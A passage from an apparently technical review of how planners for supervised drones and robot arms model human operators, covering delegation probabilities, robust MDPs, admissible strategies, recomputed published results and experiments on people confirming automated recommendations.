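The delegation model can be drawn in the same triangle. If the drone would choose road X, then X has a probability of at least p_del and the operator divides the rest freely. The allowed region is the full triangle scaled by 1 − p_del towards corner X. At p_del = 0.4, its sides are 60% as long and its area is 36% of the original. Fairness corresponds to the triangle without its edges, at least for memoryless operators.

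At w5 the operator chooses between r3, r4 and w4, and a drone that still has to reach w6 should take r3. If the drone turns back from the other two roads, the flight takes 120/c on average, as under delegation, where c is the probability that the operator chooses r3. Suppose data from three groups of operators give the distributions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) over r3, r4 and w4.

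| Model of the operator at w5 | Lowest chance of r3 | Worst-case expected time to w6 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0 | unbounded |
| Fair | above 0, with no minimum | unbounded |
| Delegation with p_del = 0.4 | 0.4 | 300 |
| Triangle from the three groups | 0.2 | 600 |
| Equal odds | 1/3 | 360 |

The triangle from data stays in the same place whatever the drone's goal, while the delegation triangle moves with the goal. For a drone at w5 that still has to reach w2, the preferred road would be r4, so the delegation model would shrink the triangle towards that corner instead. Delegation is therefore easier to carry over to a new mission, but only the data triangle can capture an operator's reluctance to use a particular road.

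### Directed refinement

A region from a small sample may be so large that the guarantee is useless. Feng and colleagues propose to improve it through *directed game refinement*. The planner first solves the game and finds the corner that limits the mission's performance. Researchers then study operator behaviour around that corner, correct the distribution, and solve the game again. They repeat this until the result is good enough.

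In the example, the third group determines the worst case. If further observation changes its distribution to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), the worst case falls from 600 to 400 units. More data on the first group would not change the worst case.

But the bottleneck depends on the mission. A drone that flies from w5 to w2 can use r4, which takes 3 legs, or w4, which takes 4, and needs to turn back only from r3. The first group now causes the longest flights because it picks r3 half the time. Its average number of legs, z, satisfies z = 0.3 · 3 + 0.2 · 4 + 0.5 · (2 + z), so z = 5.4. The same calculation gives 5 legs for the second group and about 3.9 for the third. Effort spent on the third group for the mission to w6 would not improve the guarantee for this mission.

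The stopping rule also needs care. A corner can look bad partly because of an unlucky sample, and a team that stops collecting data as soon as the computed time is acceptable will tend to stop on a lucky sample. Checking the final region against fresh observations would guard against this. Feng and colleagues describe the process but do not test it.

### Interval and robust MDPs

Robust MDPs, in which the planner prepares for the worst member of a set of distributions, use regions of this kind too. In an *interval MDP*, the set consists of a lower and an upper limit for each probability. The min-max equation for costs becomes

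v(s) = min over actions a of max over μ in U(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + Σ μ(s′) · v(s′) ],

where U(s, a) is the set of allowed distributions. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning*, point out that each step of value iteration now has two stages. The planner first solves a small optimisation problem for every state and action to find the worst distribution, and only then updates the values.

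With intervals, the small problem is easy to solve. The planner gives every outcome its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst outcome first, moving to the next worst whenever an upper limit is reached. Suppose the limits at w5 are 0.2 to 0.5 for r3, 0.3 to 0.4 for r4 and 0.1 to 0.3 for w4. The lower limits add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4. r4 can take 0.1 and w4 can take 0.2, so the last 0.1 must go to r3. The drone therefore gets r3 with probability at least 0.3, and the worst-case time is 400 units instead of the 600 that r3's lower limit of 0.2 would give. Evidence that an operator rarely makes an unhelpful choice can thus improve the guarantee as much as evidence about the helpful choice.

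Designers can compute such intervals from counts. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, implies that with n independent observations of m options, all the true probabilities lie within

√( ln(2m/δ) / 2n )

of the observed frequencies, with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose operators at w5 picked r3 in 30 of 100 decisions. For m = 3 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.155, so the lower limit is about 0.145 and the worst-case time is about 826 units. With 300 out of 1,000, the margin shrinks to 0.049 and the time to about 478. The observed frequency alone would give 400.

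The resulting guarantee is that, with 95% confidence based on the data, missions stay within the limit on average. The confidence level accounts only for sampling error, not for later changes in the operators' habits.

Robust models usually let the worst case vary independently from state to state, which keeps the equation simple but can make the guarantee too cautious. For example, one group of operators might give the drone its preferred road 60% of the time at w2 and 20% at w5, while another group does the reverse. A model with a separate set of probabilities for each checkpoint allows 20% at both, although neither group behaves that way. To exclude that case, the model would have to record which group the operator belongs to, even though the planner can't observe it directly.

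### Probabilities over sets of roads

Yu and colleagues use a simpler kind of set for a robot that builds an arch out of blocks while a person in the same workspace may move them. The robot has a "trembling hand", meaning it sometimes issues a different command from the one it intended. For example, when it intends action a, it issues a with probability 0.9 and two other actions with probabilities 0.04 and 0.06. The person can respond to each command in several ways, and the model assigns no probabilities to these responses.

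Each intended action therefore leads to several *sets* of possible next states. The model has a probability for each set but none for the states within it. If V(s) is the probability of completing the task from state s in the worst case, then

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ T(s, a, Θ) · min over s′ in Θ of V(s′),

where the sum runs over the sets Θ and T(s, a, Θ) is the probability of each. The planner only has to find the worst state in each set and take the average, so it avoids the optimisation problem of a general robust MDP.

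Delegation has this form. When the drone would choose r7 at w2, chance selects the set {r7} with probability p_del and the set {r5, r6, r7, r9} otherwise. Designers can add sets to model what they know about operators beyond p_del. At w6, where r8 lies in the restricted zone, they might know that operators delegate in 40% of cases, choose between r2 and r3 in another 50%, and could do anything in the remaining 10%. If the drone never chooses r8 when the operator delegates, it enters the zone with probability at most 0.1 on each visit, compared with at most 0.6 when only delegation is modeled.

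These sets still don't stop the person from undoing the robot's work forever. Yu and colleagues limit the person to K moves, because otherwise the robot couldn't be guaranteed to finish. The same limit works for the drone. If the operator can refuse at most K times and then has to delegate, the flight from w1 to w2 and w6 takes at most 300 + 120K units, or 660 for K = 3. This bound holds for every mission, while the bounds from a delegation probability hold only on average.

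The model has to count the moves, which makes it larger. For an arch of five blocks, raising the limit K from 3 to 8 increased the number of states from 1,724 to 3,879 and the time to compute a strategy from 46 to 347 seconds. A limit on interventions is a strong assumption about a person, but for a supervised drone the software could enforce it as an operating rule.

### Assumptions in the specification

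Designers can also leave the model unrestricted and write the assumption into the requirement. Feng and colleagues suggest specifications of the form φᴬ → φᴳ, where φᴬ describes what the operator is assumed to do and φᴳ what the drone must achieve. The drone must meet φᴳ only when the operator satisfies φᴬ. They mention this as an extension and don't work out an example.

An implication is also true when its first part is false, so a drone can satisfy the specification by making the assumption fail. Suppose the assumption is "the operator makes at most five road decisions in a mission" and the operator never delegates. A drone that keeps turning back to w2 forces a sixth decision. The assumption is then false, and the specification holds even if the drone never reaches w6.

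A better assumption is one the drone can't break. For example, φᴬ could require that the operator picks r7 at least once in any ten consecutive visits to w2. The drone then faces at most nine refusals, and its flight takes at most 300 + 9 · 120 = 1,380 units. This is a version of fairness with a deadline. A delegation probability of 0.1 also gives 1,380 units, but as an average rather than a maximum.

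This approach is flexible because a formula can describe patterns over time that a single probability can't. Designers still need evidence that operators satisfy the formula, and the drone's guarantees don't cover operators who violate it.

### Strategies for missions without a guarantee

If the operator never delegates and no other assumption applies, every drone strategy for the mission to w2 and w6 has an infinite worst case. A planner that compares only worst cases therefore ranks a drone that flies towards w2 the same as one that circles between r1 and r2 forever. *Admissibility Over Winning* (Muvvala and Lahijanian, 2024) addresses this problem for games without chance, in which a robot works next to a person.

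One approach is to compare robot strategies by *dominance*. One strategy weakly dominates another if its cost is never higher, whatever the operator does, and is lower for at least one way the operator might act. A strategy is *admissible* if no other strategy weakly dominates it. Circling between r1 and r2 isn't admissible because it never completes the mission, whereas flying to w2 completes it if the operator picks r7.

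Admissible strategies always exist, but the condition is weak. To narrow the choice, Muvvala and Lahijanian divide the states into three regions. In the *winning* region, the robot can force completion. In the *losing* region, it can't finish even if the person cooperates. In the *pending* region, it can finish only with some cooperation, and almost any move that stays in this region belongs to some admissible strategy. They therefore add a rule for each situation:

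- If the robot can force completion, it picks the strategy with the lowest worst-case cost and breaks ties by the cost with a cooperative person.
- If it can't, it avoids the losing region and keeps a route to the goal open.
- If it can't guarantee even that, it assumes that the person won't deliberately make the task impossible, and prepares for the worst case that remains.

Muvvala and Lahijanian's main test is a simulated manipulation task with three objects, in which the person can move an object to a place that the robot can't reach. No strategy guarantees completion, and at the start none guarantees that the task stays possible. The robot begins on the hopeful assumption and picks up the object that the person could put out of reach. From then on it can keep the task possible, and it waits for a chance to finish. Muvvala and Lahijanian admit that the hopeful rule can be overly optimistic.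 The rule also allows the robot to fetch a different object first, in the hope that the person will move the critical one to where it belongs.

Every road on the drone's map runs both ways, so the operator can't make the mission impossible and the second rule applies. The algorithm for this rule keeps the moves that bring the goal closer if the operator cooperates. From w1, this sends the drone towards w2, where a cooperative operator would let it finish in 5 legs. If the operator sends it to r5, w6 is 4 legs away in either direction, so the rule allows the drone to turn back or continue to w5. The rule doesn't determine which is better, because that depends on how likely the operator is to help at each place. Admissibility also doesn't provide an estimate of how long the mission will take.

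### Operators from a known list

One way to stop the worst-case operator from inventing behaviours is to list the possible behaviours in advance. *Anticipating Oblivious Opponents in Stochastic Games* (Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, 2024) assumes an opponent who follows one of several known strategies. The opponent may switch between them with known probabilities but is *oblivious*, meaning that the system's actions don't influence the choice of strategy. The system has to infer the current strategy from the opponent's past actions.

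As in the work of Costen and colleagues on tired operators, the system keeps a probability for each possibility, updates it by Bayes' rule, and then allows for a possible switch. These probabilities can take infinitely many values, which makes exact planning impractical. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues replace them with a finite set of approximate values and prove that the approximation stays within a fixed distance of the exact result, however long the interaction lasts. They also bound the loss in performance if the opponent departs from the assumptions.

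The method was tested on records of people assembling furniture and on the sequences of tools used in 25 cataract operations. The system predicted the next tool or action, and when there were more than 30 options, it was right up to 40% of the time. The people in the recordings couldn't react to the predictions, so the tests don't show whether operators stay oblivious when a machine responds to them.

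The two operators from the small mission, the cautious one and the one who picks r7 at w2 and r3 at w6, illustrate how a list of possible operators can help the drone. If the drone knows their habits but not which of them is on duty, it finds out at the first checkpoint. The averages again assume equal odds at w5.

| First destination | Cautious operator | Other operator | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
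| w2 | 11 legs | 5 legs | 11 legs |
| w6 | 8 legs | 9.5 legs | 9.5 legs |

Flying to w6 first guarantees the drone an average of at most 9.5 legs, or 570 time units, however often each operator is on duty. If those frequencies are known, the drone can do better by using them to choose where to fly first. Let q be the probability that the other operator is on duty. Flying to w2 first takes 11 − 6q legs on average and flying to w6 first takes 8 + 1.5q, so w2 is the better choice when q is above 0.4.

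The guarantee depends on the list being complete. A third operator who picks r3 at w6 and then at every visit to w5 would keep the drone from w2 forever. Such an operator could be too rare to appear in the records.

### Comparing the assumptions

The table compares these models with the delegation probability. Each guarantee also depends on the rest of the model, such as the map and the chances of a good image.

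| Approach | Assumption about the operator | Data needed | What the planner can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation probability | Leaves the road to the drone with at least a known probability at every visit | Counts of delegations | A limit on the average time, if the drone can recover from every refusal |
| Fairness | Never neglects an available option forever | None, and no finite log can refute it | Completion with probability 1 in the drone mission, but no limit on the average time |
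| Operating region, interval or robust MDP | Chooses with probabilities inside a known set | Counts for every road at every checkpoint | A limit on the average time, if helpful roads keep a minimum probability |
| Probabilities over sets of roads | Chooses from each set of roads with a known probability | Counts of broad types of choice | A worst-case probability or average, often with less computation than a general robust MDP |
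| Limit on interventions | Refuses at most K times | Logs, or a rule that the software enforces | A limit on the flight time of every mission |
| Assumption in the specification | Satisfies a stated formula | Evidence that operators satisfy it | The stated goal, but only while the assumption holds |
| Admissible strategies | None at first; if necessary, that the operator won't make the task impossible | None | Completion where the robot can force it; elsewhere, a reasonable attempt |
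| Known list of strategies | Follows a listed strategy and doesn't react to the drone | Records that reveal the strategies, and their frequencies for an average over operators | A limit on the average time for the listed operators, if each lets the drone finish |

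## Computed case studies: what the models predict

Feng and colleagues computed plans for their drone mission first under the MDP model of the operator and then under the game model. The operator's parameters are invented, so the results show how the plans respond to changes in the operator but don't predict how long a real mission would take. The map is small enough to check many of the published numbers by hand, and some of them don't fit the published model.

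### An operator with fixed habits

The MDP has about 60,000 states, far fewer than the 10 billion that PRISM can handle. The baseline setting uses the usual image probabilities (0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high), an operator who tires after 10 images, and a fatigue discount factor of 0.7. Feng and colleagues based the discount on studies of people who watch for rare signals. In one study they cite, response rates began to decline after as little as 3 minutes and eventually levelled off at 70% to 80% of the initial rates.

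In the first experiments, the drone has to photograph all six waypoints as quickly as possible. The mission takes less time if the operator starts out more accurate, tires later or loses less accuracy when tired. This result is mainly a check that the model is sensible, since the drone has to loiter again after every bad image.

The mission to w1, w2 and w6 gives more informative results because the drone has to trade time against risk. In the baseline setting, the fastest plan takes about 400 time units, with an expected 0.75 visits to restricted zones. Avoiding the zones completely takes at least 1,040 units.

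The road table explains why safety costs so much. All three numbers fit a probability of 1/2 for r7 at w2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the other three roads. The fastest plan goes to w2 first. It continues to w6 if the operator picks r7 (3 legs) or r9 (5 legs, by way of w1), and turns back from r5 and r6 to ask again. The expected number of legs from w2, y, satisfies

y = (1/2) · 3 + (1/6) · 5 + (1/3)(2 + y), so y = 4.5.

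The 2 legs from w1 to w2 bring the total to 6.5 legs, or 390 units, and repeated images add about 5 more. The probability that the drone finishes via r7, and so passes through the restricted zone, is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/6) = 0.75.

A drone that must avoid every restricted zone can finish only by r9. It has to turn back from the other three roads, so the expected number of legs from w2, z, satisfies

z = (1/6) · 5 + (5/6)(2 + z), which gives z = 15.

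The whole mission takes 17 legs, or 1,020 time units, plus about 20 for images. Most of the extra time comes from waiting for an operator who rarely picks the safe road.

Feng and colleagues also varied the operator's accuracy, fatigue and road choices. Fatigue changed the trade-off least and road choices changed it most, in a way they call irregular. The same calculation shows where the irregularity comes from. The table gives flight times without loitering, for an operator who picks r8 at w6 as often as r7 at w2.

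| Chance of r7 at w2 | Fastest plan | Expected visits to the zone | Plan that avoids the zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 480 | 0.50 | 780 |
| 0.5 | 390 | 0.75 | 1,020 |
| 0.8 | 328 | 0.92 | 2,100 |

An operator who prefers the risky road makes missions at the fast end of the curve faster and those at the safe end slower. The experiment adds to the earlier case against fixed probabilities for road choices, because those probabilities affect the result most.

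### Completion time in the game

For the game, Feng and colleagues plotted the worst-case expected time against delegation probabilities from 0.4 to 1. It falls from about 500 units at p_del = 0.4 to about 300 when the operator always delegates. The formula derived earlier, 180 + 120/p_del, gives flying times of 480 and 300, so loitering adds up to 20 units. More delegation also helped the drone in the version by Castro and colleagues.

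The published chart has five curves, one for each value of the fatigue discount factor f from 0.2 to 1, and the operator tires almost immediately. These curves can be used to test whether the typo in the game code affected the results.

With f = 0.2, a tired operator should get a good image with probability 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.18 under low workload and 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16 under high workload. The average is 0.17, so the drone would wait about 49 time units on each visit to a waypoint. The MDP code on the PRISM website works this way. With the typo, a tired operator under high workload always gets a good image, so the average probability is (0.18 + 1)/2 = 0.59 and the wait is about 7 time units.

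In the code, the operator is always rested for the first image, even with the lowest fatigue threshold. Adding the waits (1 at w1 and an average of 1/p_del at w2) to the formula gives the following times.

| Delegation probability | Flying only | Published code, f = 1 | Published code, f = 0.2 | Corrected code, f = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 302 | 309 | 358 |
| 0.7 | 351 | 354 | 364 | 430 |
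| 0.5 | 420 | 423 | 436 | 526 |
| 0.4 | 480 | 483 | 500 | 611 |

The vertical axis of the published chart ends at 500. The published code's results stay within that limit for every value of f, but some of the corrected code's results exceed it, so the typo was probably already in the program that produced the chart.

The error hides an interaction between fatigue and delegation. Each refusal brings the drone back to w2 for another image, so a tired operator adds more time when delegation is rare. Feng and colleagues instead explain that the curves don't cross because fatigue affects only loitering, independently of the delegation probability. In the corrected code, the gap between f = 1 and f = 0.2 grows from 54 units at p_del = 1 to 125 at p_del = 0.4. In the published code, it grows only from 7 to 17, so the curves look almost parallel.

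The typo may also explain a surprising result in a second analysis of the game. Wiltsche (2015), in *Assume-Guarantee Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games*, compared operators of very different accuracy at a delegation probability of 0.5. The best operator had a 0.9 chance of a good image under low workload and 0.8 under high workload, and the worst had 0.2 and 0.1. Mission times differed by at most 10%, although the worst operator needs nearly six times as many images even when rested.

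Wiltsche gives the fatigue threshold as 10 images in the text and 2 in the chart's caption. With a threshold of 2, the fastest guaranteed mission in the published code takes about 426 units with the best operator and 465 with the worst, which is 9% longer. In the corrected code, the times are about 429 and 663, so the worst operator takes over 50% longer. Most of the apparent robustness therefore seems to come from the typo, which turns half of a tired operator's images into good ones.

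Wiltsche's broader conclusion, that the mission is more sensitive to delegation than to accuracy, still holds after the correction. Lowering p_del from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the worst-case flight time from 420 units to 1,380, which is more than replacing the best operator with the worst does.

### Time and risk in the game

When the drone has to limit both time and visits to restricted zones, the published curves show, as expected, that faster missions carry more risk and that avoiding the zones takes longer when the operator delegates less often. The ends of each curve are the plans derived earlier, the fast one through r7 and the safe one through r9.

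| Delegation probability | Fastest plan, one visit | Safe plan, no visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 420 | 540 |
| 0.4 | 480 | 600 |
| 0.3 | 580 | 700 |
| 0.2 | 780 | 900 |
| 0.1 | 1,380 | 1,500 |

Requiring safety adds 120 units in the game at every delegation probability, compared with about 630 in the MDP. The game's safe plan at p_del = 0.5 takes at most 540 units with any operator, which is less than the 1,020 units that the MDP's safe plan averages with one particular operator.

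This is compatible with Feng and colleagues' statement that missions perform worse in the game because the game assumes less about the operator. Their statement holds for the comparison they make, between the MDP and a game in which the operator never delegates. But a game with p_del = 0.5 includes an assumption that the MDP lacks, that the drone gets its choice of road at least half the time. In the MDP, the operator picks r9 only one time in six. If the delegation probability is also 1/6, the game's safe plan takes 300 + 120 · 6 = 1,020 units, exactly the MDP's figure.

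Two such results are therefore comparable only if the game allows the operator described by the MDP. In that case, the game's worst case can't be better than the MDP's best average. If the game excludes that operator, either result can be better, and the difference doesn't measure how much performance is lost by planning for the worst case.

### Results that do not fit the model

Feng and colleagues give an expected completion time of around 3,500 units for an operator who never delegates. But on the published map, such an operator can trap the drone in an endless loop, and the published query counts all the time an endless mission accumulates, so the worst-case time should be infinite. According to the formula, 3,500 units would correspond to an operator who delegates about 3.6% of the time.

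The charts for time and risk also conflict with the formula. One has curves for delegation probabilities of 0 and 0.1 on a time axis that ends at 1,200 units, but the formula gives at least 1,380 units at 0.1 and no finite time at 0. The curve for 0 also conflicts with the figure of 3,500 in the same paper, if both refer to the same mission. Another chart compares four levels of operator accuracy at p_del = 0.1 on an axis from 400 to 1,100 units. That whole range is below the formula's minimum of 1,380, which doesn't include any time for images.

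Wiltsche's charts are closer to the formula. They omit the curve for p_del = 0, extend the axis to 1,400 units, and compare accuracy levels at p_del = 0.5 instead of 0.1. The fastest plan at p_del = 0.1 now barely fits on the axis if loitering adds no more than 20 units, but the safe plan, at 1,500 units, still doesn't.

Wiltsche also changes the endless-loop example to a mission that has to visit w3. He notes that the drone could cycle between waypoints forever, but argues that it has no incentive to do so when its goal is to save time. That argument covers only the drone's own choices, and the operator could still force a loop on the mission to w1, w2 and w6.

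One possible cause is that value iteration stopped too early, which gives a finite number even if the true value is infinite. Wiltsche stopped the trade-off computations after 100 iterations. In the game code, a refusal at w2 takes seven moves, from sending the image to flying back. If each iteration covers one more move, 100 iterations cover about 14 refusals. At p_del = 0.1, the chance of at least 14 refusals in a row is 0.9¹⁴, or about 23%, so the computation would leave out a substantial part of the expected time.

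Wiltsche reports no significant change in the curves beyond 100 iterations, which is evidence against early stopping as the explanation. A different version of the map or the model could also have produced the published numbers. The cause is still unknown, but rerunning the published game with lower and upper bounds on its value would show whether early stopping can explain the discrepancy.

Until then, the completion-time chart is the more reliable result because it covers only delegation probabilities of 0.4 and above, where the formula and the published times agree. The trade-off charts could mislead a designer at low delegation rates. For example, a designer using the chart that ends at 1,200 units might set a time budget that the drone can't guarantee with an operator who delegates 10% of the time.

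### A robot arm beside a person

In a different task, Muvvala and colleagues compared two ways of limiting a person's interference. A robot arm has to put objects in their assigned places, and a person in the same workspace can move them. As in their tic-tac-toe example, the model assigns probabilities to slips (here, the robot's failed grasps) but not to the person's choices.

The person and the robot act at the same time, but games with simultaneous moves are harder to solve than turn-based ones. Muvvala and colleagues therefore model the interaction as a sequence of turns. They assume that the person can't interrupt the robot while it is grasping or placing, and that the person's moves take priority at all other times.

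Earlier work had often allowed the person a fixed total number of moves. Muvvala and colleagues object that this can make the robot draw the wrong conclusion from what it sees. If the limit is 30, the robot acts after the 30th move as though the person will never interfere again, even though someone who has interfered 30 times is arguably more likely to do it again.

In the first alternative, the person gets one move for each move by the robot, and neither side can save unused turns for later. The person can then undo everything the robot does, so no strategy guarantees that the robot finishes the task. In the second alternative, there is a 5% chance in every state that the person stops interfering for good. The person still chooses freely until then, but the robot can guarantee that it finishes the task.

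The second rule resembles a delegation probability, except that a person who withdraws from the robot's task never returns, whereas a drone operator who delegates at one checkpoint may refuse at the next. If the robot needs three undisturbed moves in a row, a single withdrawal is enough, which takes 20 opportunities on average at a 5% chance each. If the person instead left each move undisturbed with an independent probability of 5%, and could undo all progress otherwise, the robot would need 8,420 moves on average, by the same calculation as for a chain of checkpoints.

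With three objects and 13 locations, the two rules lead to games of similar size, but the second takes longer to solve.

| | One move each | 5% chance of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Can the robot guarantee completion? | No | Yes |
| States | 393,800 | 401,720 |
| Transitions | 4,166,400 | 6,156,920 |
| Time to compute a strategy | 21 seconds | 75 seconds |

The models grow quickly with the number of objects. With five objects and one move each, the game has 148 states for four locations and 2.3 million for nine. Solving the larger game took about 11 minutes. With ten locations, the program that builds the model ran out of memory on a computer with 32 GB. Even these sizes required a new way of loading models into PRISM-games, because the standard method failed beyond three objects and eight locations.

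The study reports model sizes and computing times but no success rates for the pick-and-place task. It therefore shows that both rules are practical for small tasks and that only one allows a guarantee, but not how much better a robot would perform with a real person. That difference would also depend on the 5% rate, which was chosen for the benchmark, not measured. At 1%, the robot could still guarantee completion, but the person would have 100 opportunities to interfere on average before withdrawing.

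Muvvala and colleagues also tried the tic-tac-toe example on a physical robot. The model spread both players' slips over neighbouring cells with a standard deviation of one cell width. The planner computed one strategy to maximise the robot's chance of winning and another to minimise the person's.

Both strategies start in the middle of the board. When the goal is to win, the robot then tends to play near crowded areas, where a misplaced marker has fewer empty cells to land in. When the goal is to stop the person from winning, the robot leaves as many empty cells as possible around the person's best next move, so that the person is more likely to miss. A planner that didn't account for misplaced markers would have no reason to use either tactic.

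## Experiments with operators: how people choose and delegate

The delegation probabilities in the drone game and the habits in the MDP are invented. Experiments with people who supervise simulated drones give some idea of how realistic such numbers are. The experiments below measure how accurately people check a drone's position, how often they confirm a machine's recommendation, and how often they want to see a new plan. They don't include the exact decision in the drone game, where an operator either picks a road or leaves the choice to the drone.

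### Checking a drone's position

*Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) also uses PRISM-games to compute drone strategies. It addresses GPS spoofing, in which an attacker sends a drone false position signals so that it drifts off course without detecting the error. An operator can detect the spoofing by *geolocation*, comparing the live camera picture with the map at the position the drone reports.

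In their game, the drone picks one of eight compass directions and the attacker can deflect each move slightly, so a drone that picks north may fly northwest, north or northeast. The attacker's choices are left open, while the operator judges the position correctly with a probability that depends on the true and reported positions. Probabilities suit this judgement, as they suit image quality in the drone mission. The game by Feng and colleagues does the reverse and leaves the operator's choices open.

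In the experiment, 36 people supervised simulated drones in two missions, one with a high workload and one with a low workload. Requests to check a position came at random times, and the participants made 641 attempts.

| What participants compared | Share of attempts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% |

The overall error rate is about 17%. The apparent advantage of road patterns over the other two methods combined is only about 1.6 standard errors, even if all the attempts were independent. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) reported the full results in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* and found no significant difference in correct detection between strategies. They fitted *hidden Markov models*, which explain a person's visible actions by unobserved states the person moves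 between, and identified two dominant strategies. This is a modest version of the operator library that Feng and colleagues hoped for, although it describes how people look for an attack and not where they would send a drone.

Elfar and colleagues based the operator's probabilities in the game on a separate survey rather than on these error rates. Each participant rated 100 pairs of locations from very similar to very dissimilar, and the researchers trained a model to predict the ratings from features of the map. The game uses the predicted similarity as the operator's chance of being right if the drone is where it reports, and one minus the similarity if the drone is somewhere else. The probabilities therefore depend on how alike two places look to people rather than on how often operators judge correctly there. The researchers could have tested the predictions against the 641 attempts,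 but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

The game also leaves out skill and workload, and it keeps the chance of success the same when a check is repeated. The delegation model does something similar by making a new draw at every visit. But someone who can't identify a featureless stretch of countryside the first time will probably struggle the second time too.

The computed protocols specify where the drone flies and when it requests a check. The attacker, like the worst-case operator, had to be restricted. Elfar and colleagues barred it from attacking during the first stretch of the flight, because otherwise the drone might never arrive. Against the worst attack still allowed, the drone needed more than four checks to have any guaranteed chance of reaching its target. Planning eight moves ahead on a 10 by 10 grid produced a model with 2.2 million states, which took about an hour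 and a half to build.

People evaluated these protocols only indirectly, by judging images rather than by supervising flights. Each participant saw a picture of the target and two others, one of a place where an attacked drone could end up under the shortest plan and one of a place where it could end up under the safest plan. Participants said which of the two was less likely to be confused with the target. One group favoured the safest plan, as intended. The other showed no clear preference, and its members said they had been short of time and had mostly picked the image at the upper right. The paper doesn't give the number of participants.

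The second group's explanation is still useful for anyone who wants a distribution over an operator's choices. Under time pressure, people may pick whatever the screen shows first. An operator who often picks r7 at w2 may prefer that road, or may pick it because it is at the top of the menu. Only the preference would remain if the interface were redesigned.

### Confirming a machine's recommendation

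In *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wohleber and colleagues (2019) measured something closer to delegation. They had 131 psychology students supervise four simulated drones for two hours. In one task, participants counted the diamonds among other green symbols on an image. In the other, they distinguished enemy tanks from very similar friendly ones and decided whether to authorise a strike. A program recommended an answer each time, and participants had 30 seconds to confirm or change it in the symbol task and 20 seconds in the tank task.

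The recommendations were right 86.7% of the time for 67 participants and 60% of the time for the other 64. Wohleber and colleagues chose these values to lie on either side of 70%. An earlier review of 20 studies had found that automation less reliable than that was worse than no automation.

Their measure of dependence is the share of decisions in which a participant confirmed the recommendation. Participants with the reliable program confirmed far more often. The program's reliability accounted for about 75% of the variance between people in the symbol task and 62% in the tank task. The rest includes both sampling noise and lasting differences between people who worked with the same program. Neither personality tests nor questionnaires about stress predicted who would confirm more often, so designers couldn't have estimated a new operator's rate from either. (An earlier short paper, *The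 Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance*, covers the same 131 people, so it doesn't provide independent support.)

A confirmation can mean two different things. The participant may have accepted the recommendation without checking it, or may have worked out the answer and agreed. Suppose a participant accepts without checking with probability a, and otherwise always finds the right answer. If the program is right with probability r, the confirmation rate is

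C = a + (1 − a)r.

With a = 0.25, this gives C = 0.90 for the reliable program and 0.70 for the unreliable one. Confirmation would differ by 20 percentage points even if both groups trusted the program equally. Part of the measured effect of reliability must arise without any difference in trust, because people who check will agree more often with a program that is right more often.

This ambiguity does not weaken the drone's guarantee as long as the mission stays the same, because an operator who happens to agree with the drone helps it as much as one who delegates.

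An operator's acceptance rate may not hold on a new map, because only the unchecked part, a, is plausibly a trait of the operator. The rest depends on how good the drone's proposals look to them. For the participant with a = 0.25 and a logged acceptance rate of 90%, the worst-case time for the mission to w1, w2 and w6 would be 313 units. On a map where this person dislikes every road the drone proposes, the acceptance rate falls to 25% and the worst-case time rises to 660 units. The large effect of reliability suggests that acceptance depends heavily on what the machine proposes, which counts against the expectation of Feng and colleagues that the rate carries over.

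### Fatigue, workload and missing answers

Wohleber and colleagues expected tired participants to rely on the program more to save effort. The session did wear people down, and their self-reported engagement with the task fell by 1.3 standard deviations. But confirmations in the tank task became less frequent over the two hours, especially with the unreliable program, and the symbol task showed no clear trend. At first, participants tended to confirm recommendations more often than the program was right. By the end, they tended to confirm them less often than it was right, so they must have been overruling some correct recommendations.

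Wohleber and colleagues suggest that tired people refuse help because judging a recommendation is an extra task, which people drop when they run low on energy. They cite an earlier experiment on the same simulator in which overload led people to use the automation less, but also driving research in which tired drivers were more likely to switch the automation on.

The difference may arise because a driver who switches on the automation has less to do, while a participant in the tank task has to click on an answer either way. Delegating the choice of road is probably closer to the driving case, since it spares the operator a decision. Even so, the evidence doesn't support building a higher delegation probability for tired or busy operators into the model, as Feng and colleagues proposed. In the drone game, the model would then predict shorter flights when the operator might be refusing to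 delegate more often.

Because operators can drift within a session, designers also need to collect data from training sessions that last as long as real shifts. Suppose an operator's delegation rate falls steadily from 0.7 to 0.5 over two hours. A designer using only records from the start of the session would calculate a worst-case time of 351 units, but a mission at the end can take 420.

Such drift is hard to see in one person. The simulator produced only seven to nine decisions of each type per 15 minutes. With eight decisions and a true rate of 60%, the standard error is about 17 percentage points, so one person could appear to drop from 75% to 50% by chance. Wohleber and colleagues can show a trend because they average over more than 60 people in each group, but the averages don't show whether everyone drifted a little or a few people changed a lot.

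Some images got no answer before the time ran out, and this became more common after the first 45 minutes. The delegation model doesn't include this outcome. If the drone chooses for itself when the operator doesn't respond, an unanswered request works like a delegation. If it circles until somebody answers, the request adds waiting time that the model leaves out. The right way to count missing answers therefore depends on what the drone's software does when nobody responds. In a log with 60 delegations, 30 refusals and 10 missing answers, the delegation rate is 60% if missing answers count as refusals, 67% if the analyst drops them and 70% if they count as delegations.

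The participants were students with about an hour of training, and the program gave no reasons for its recommendations. Wohleber and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. Researchers would need to measure rates separately for trained crews and for newer AI systems that can explain and discuss a proposal.

### How often people want to hear from the planner

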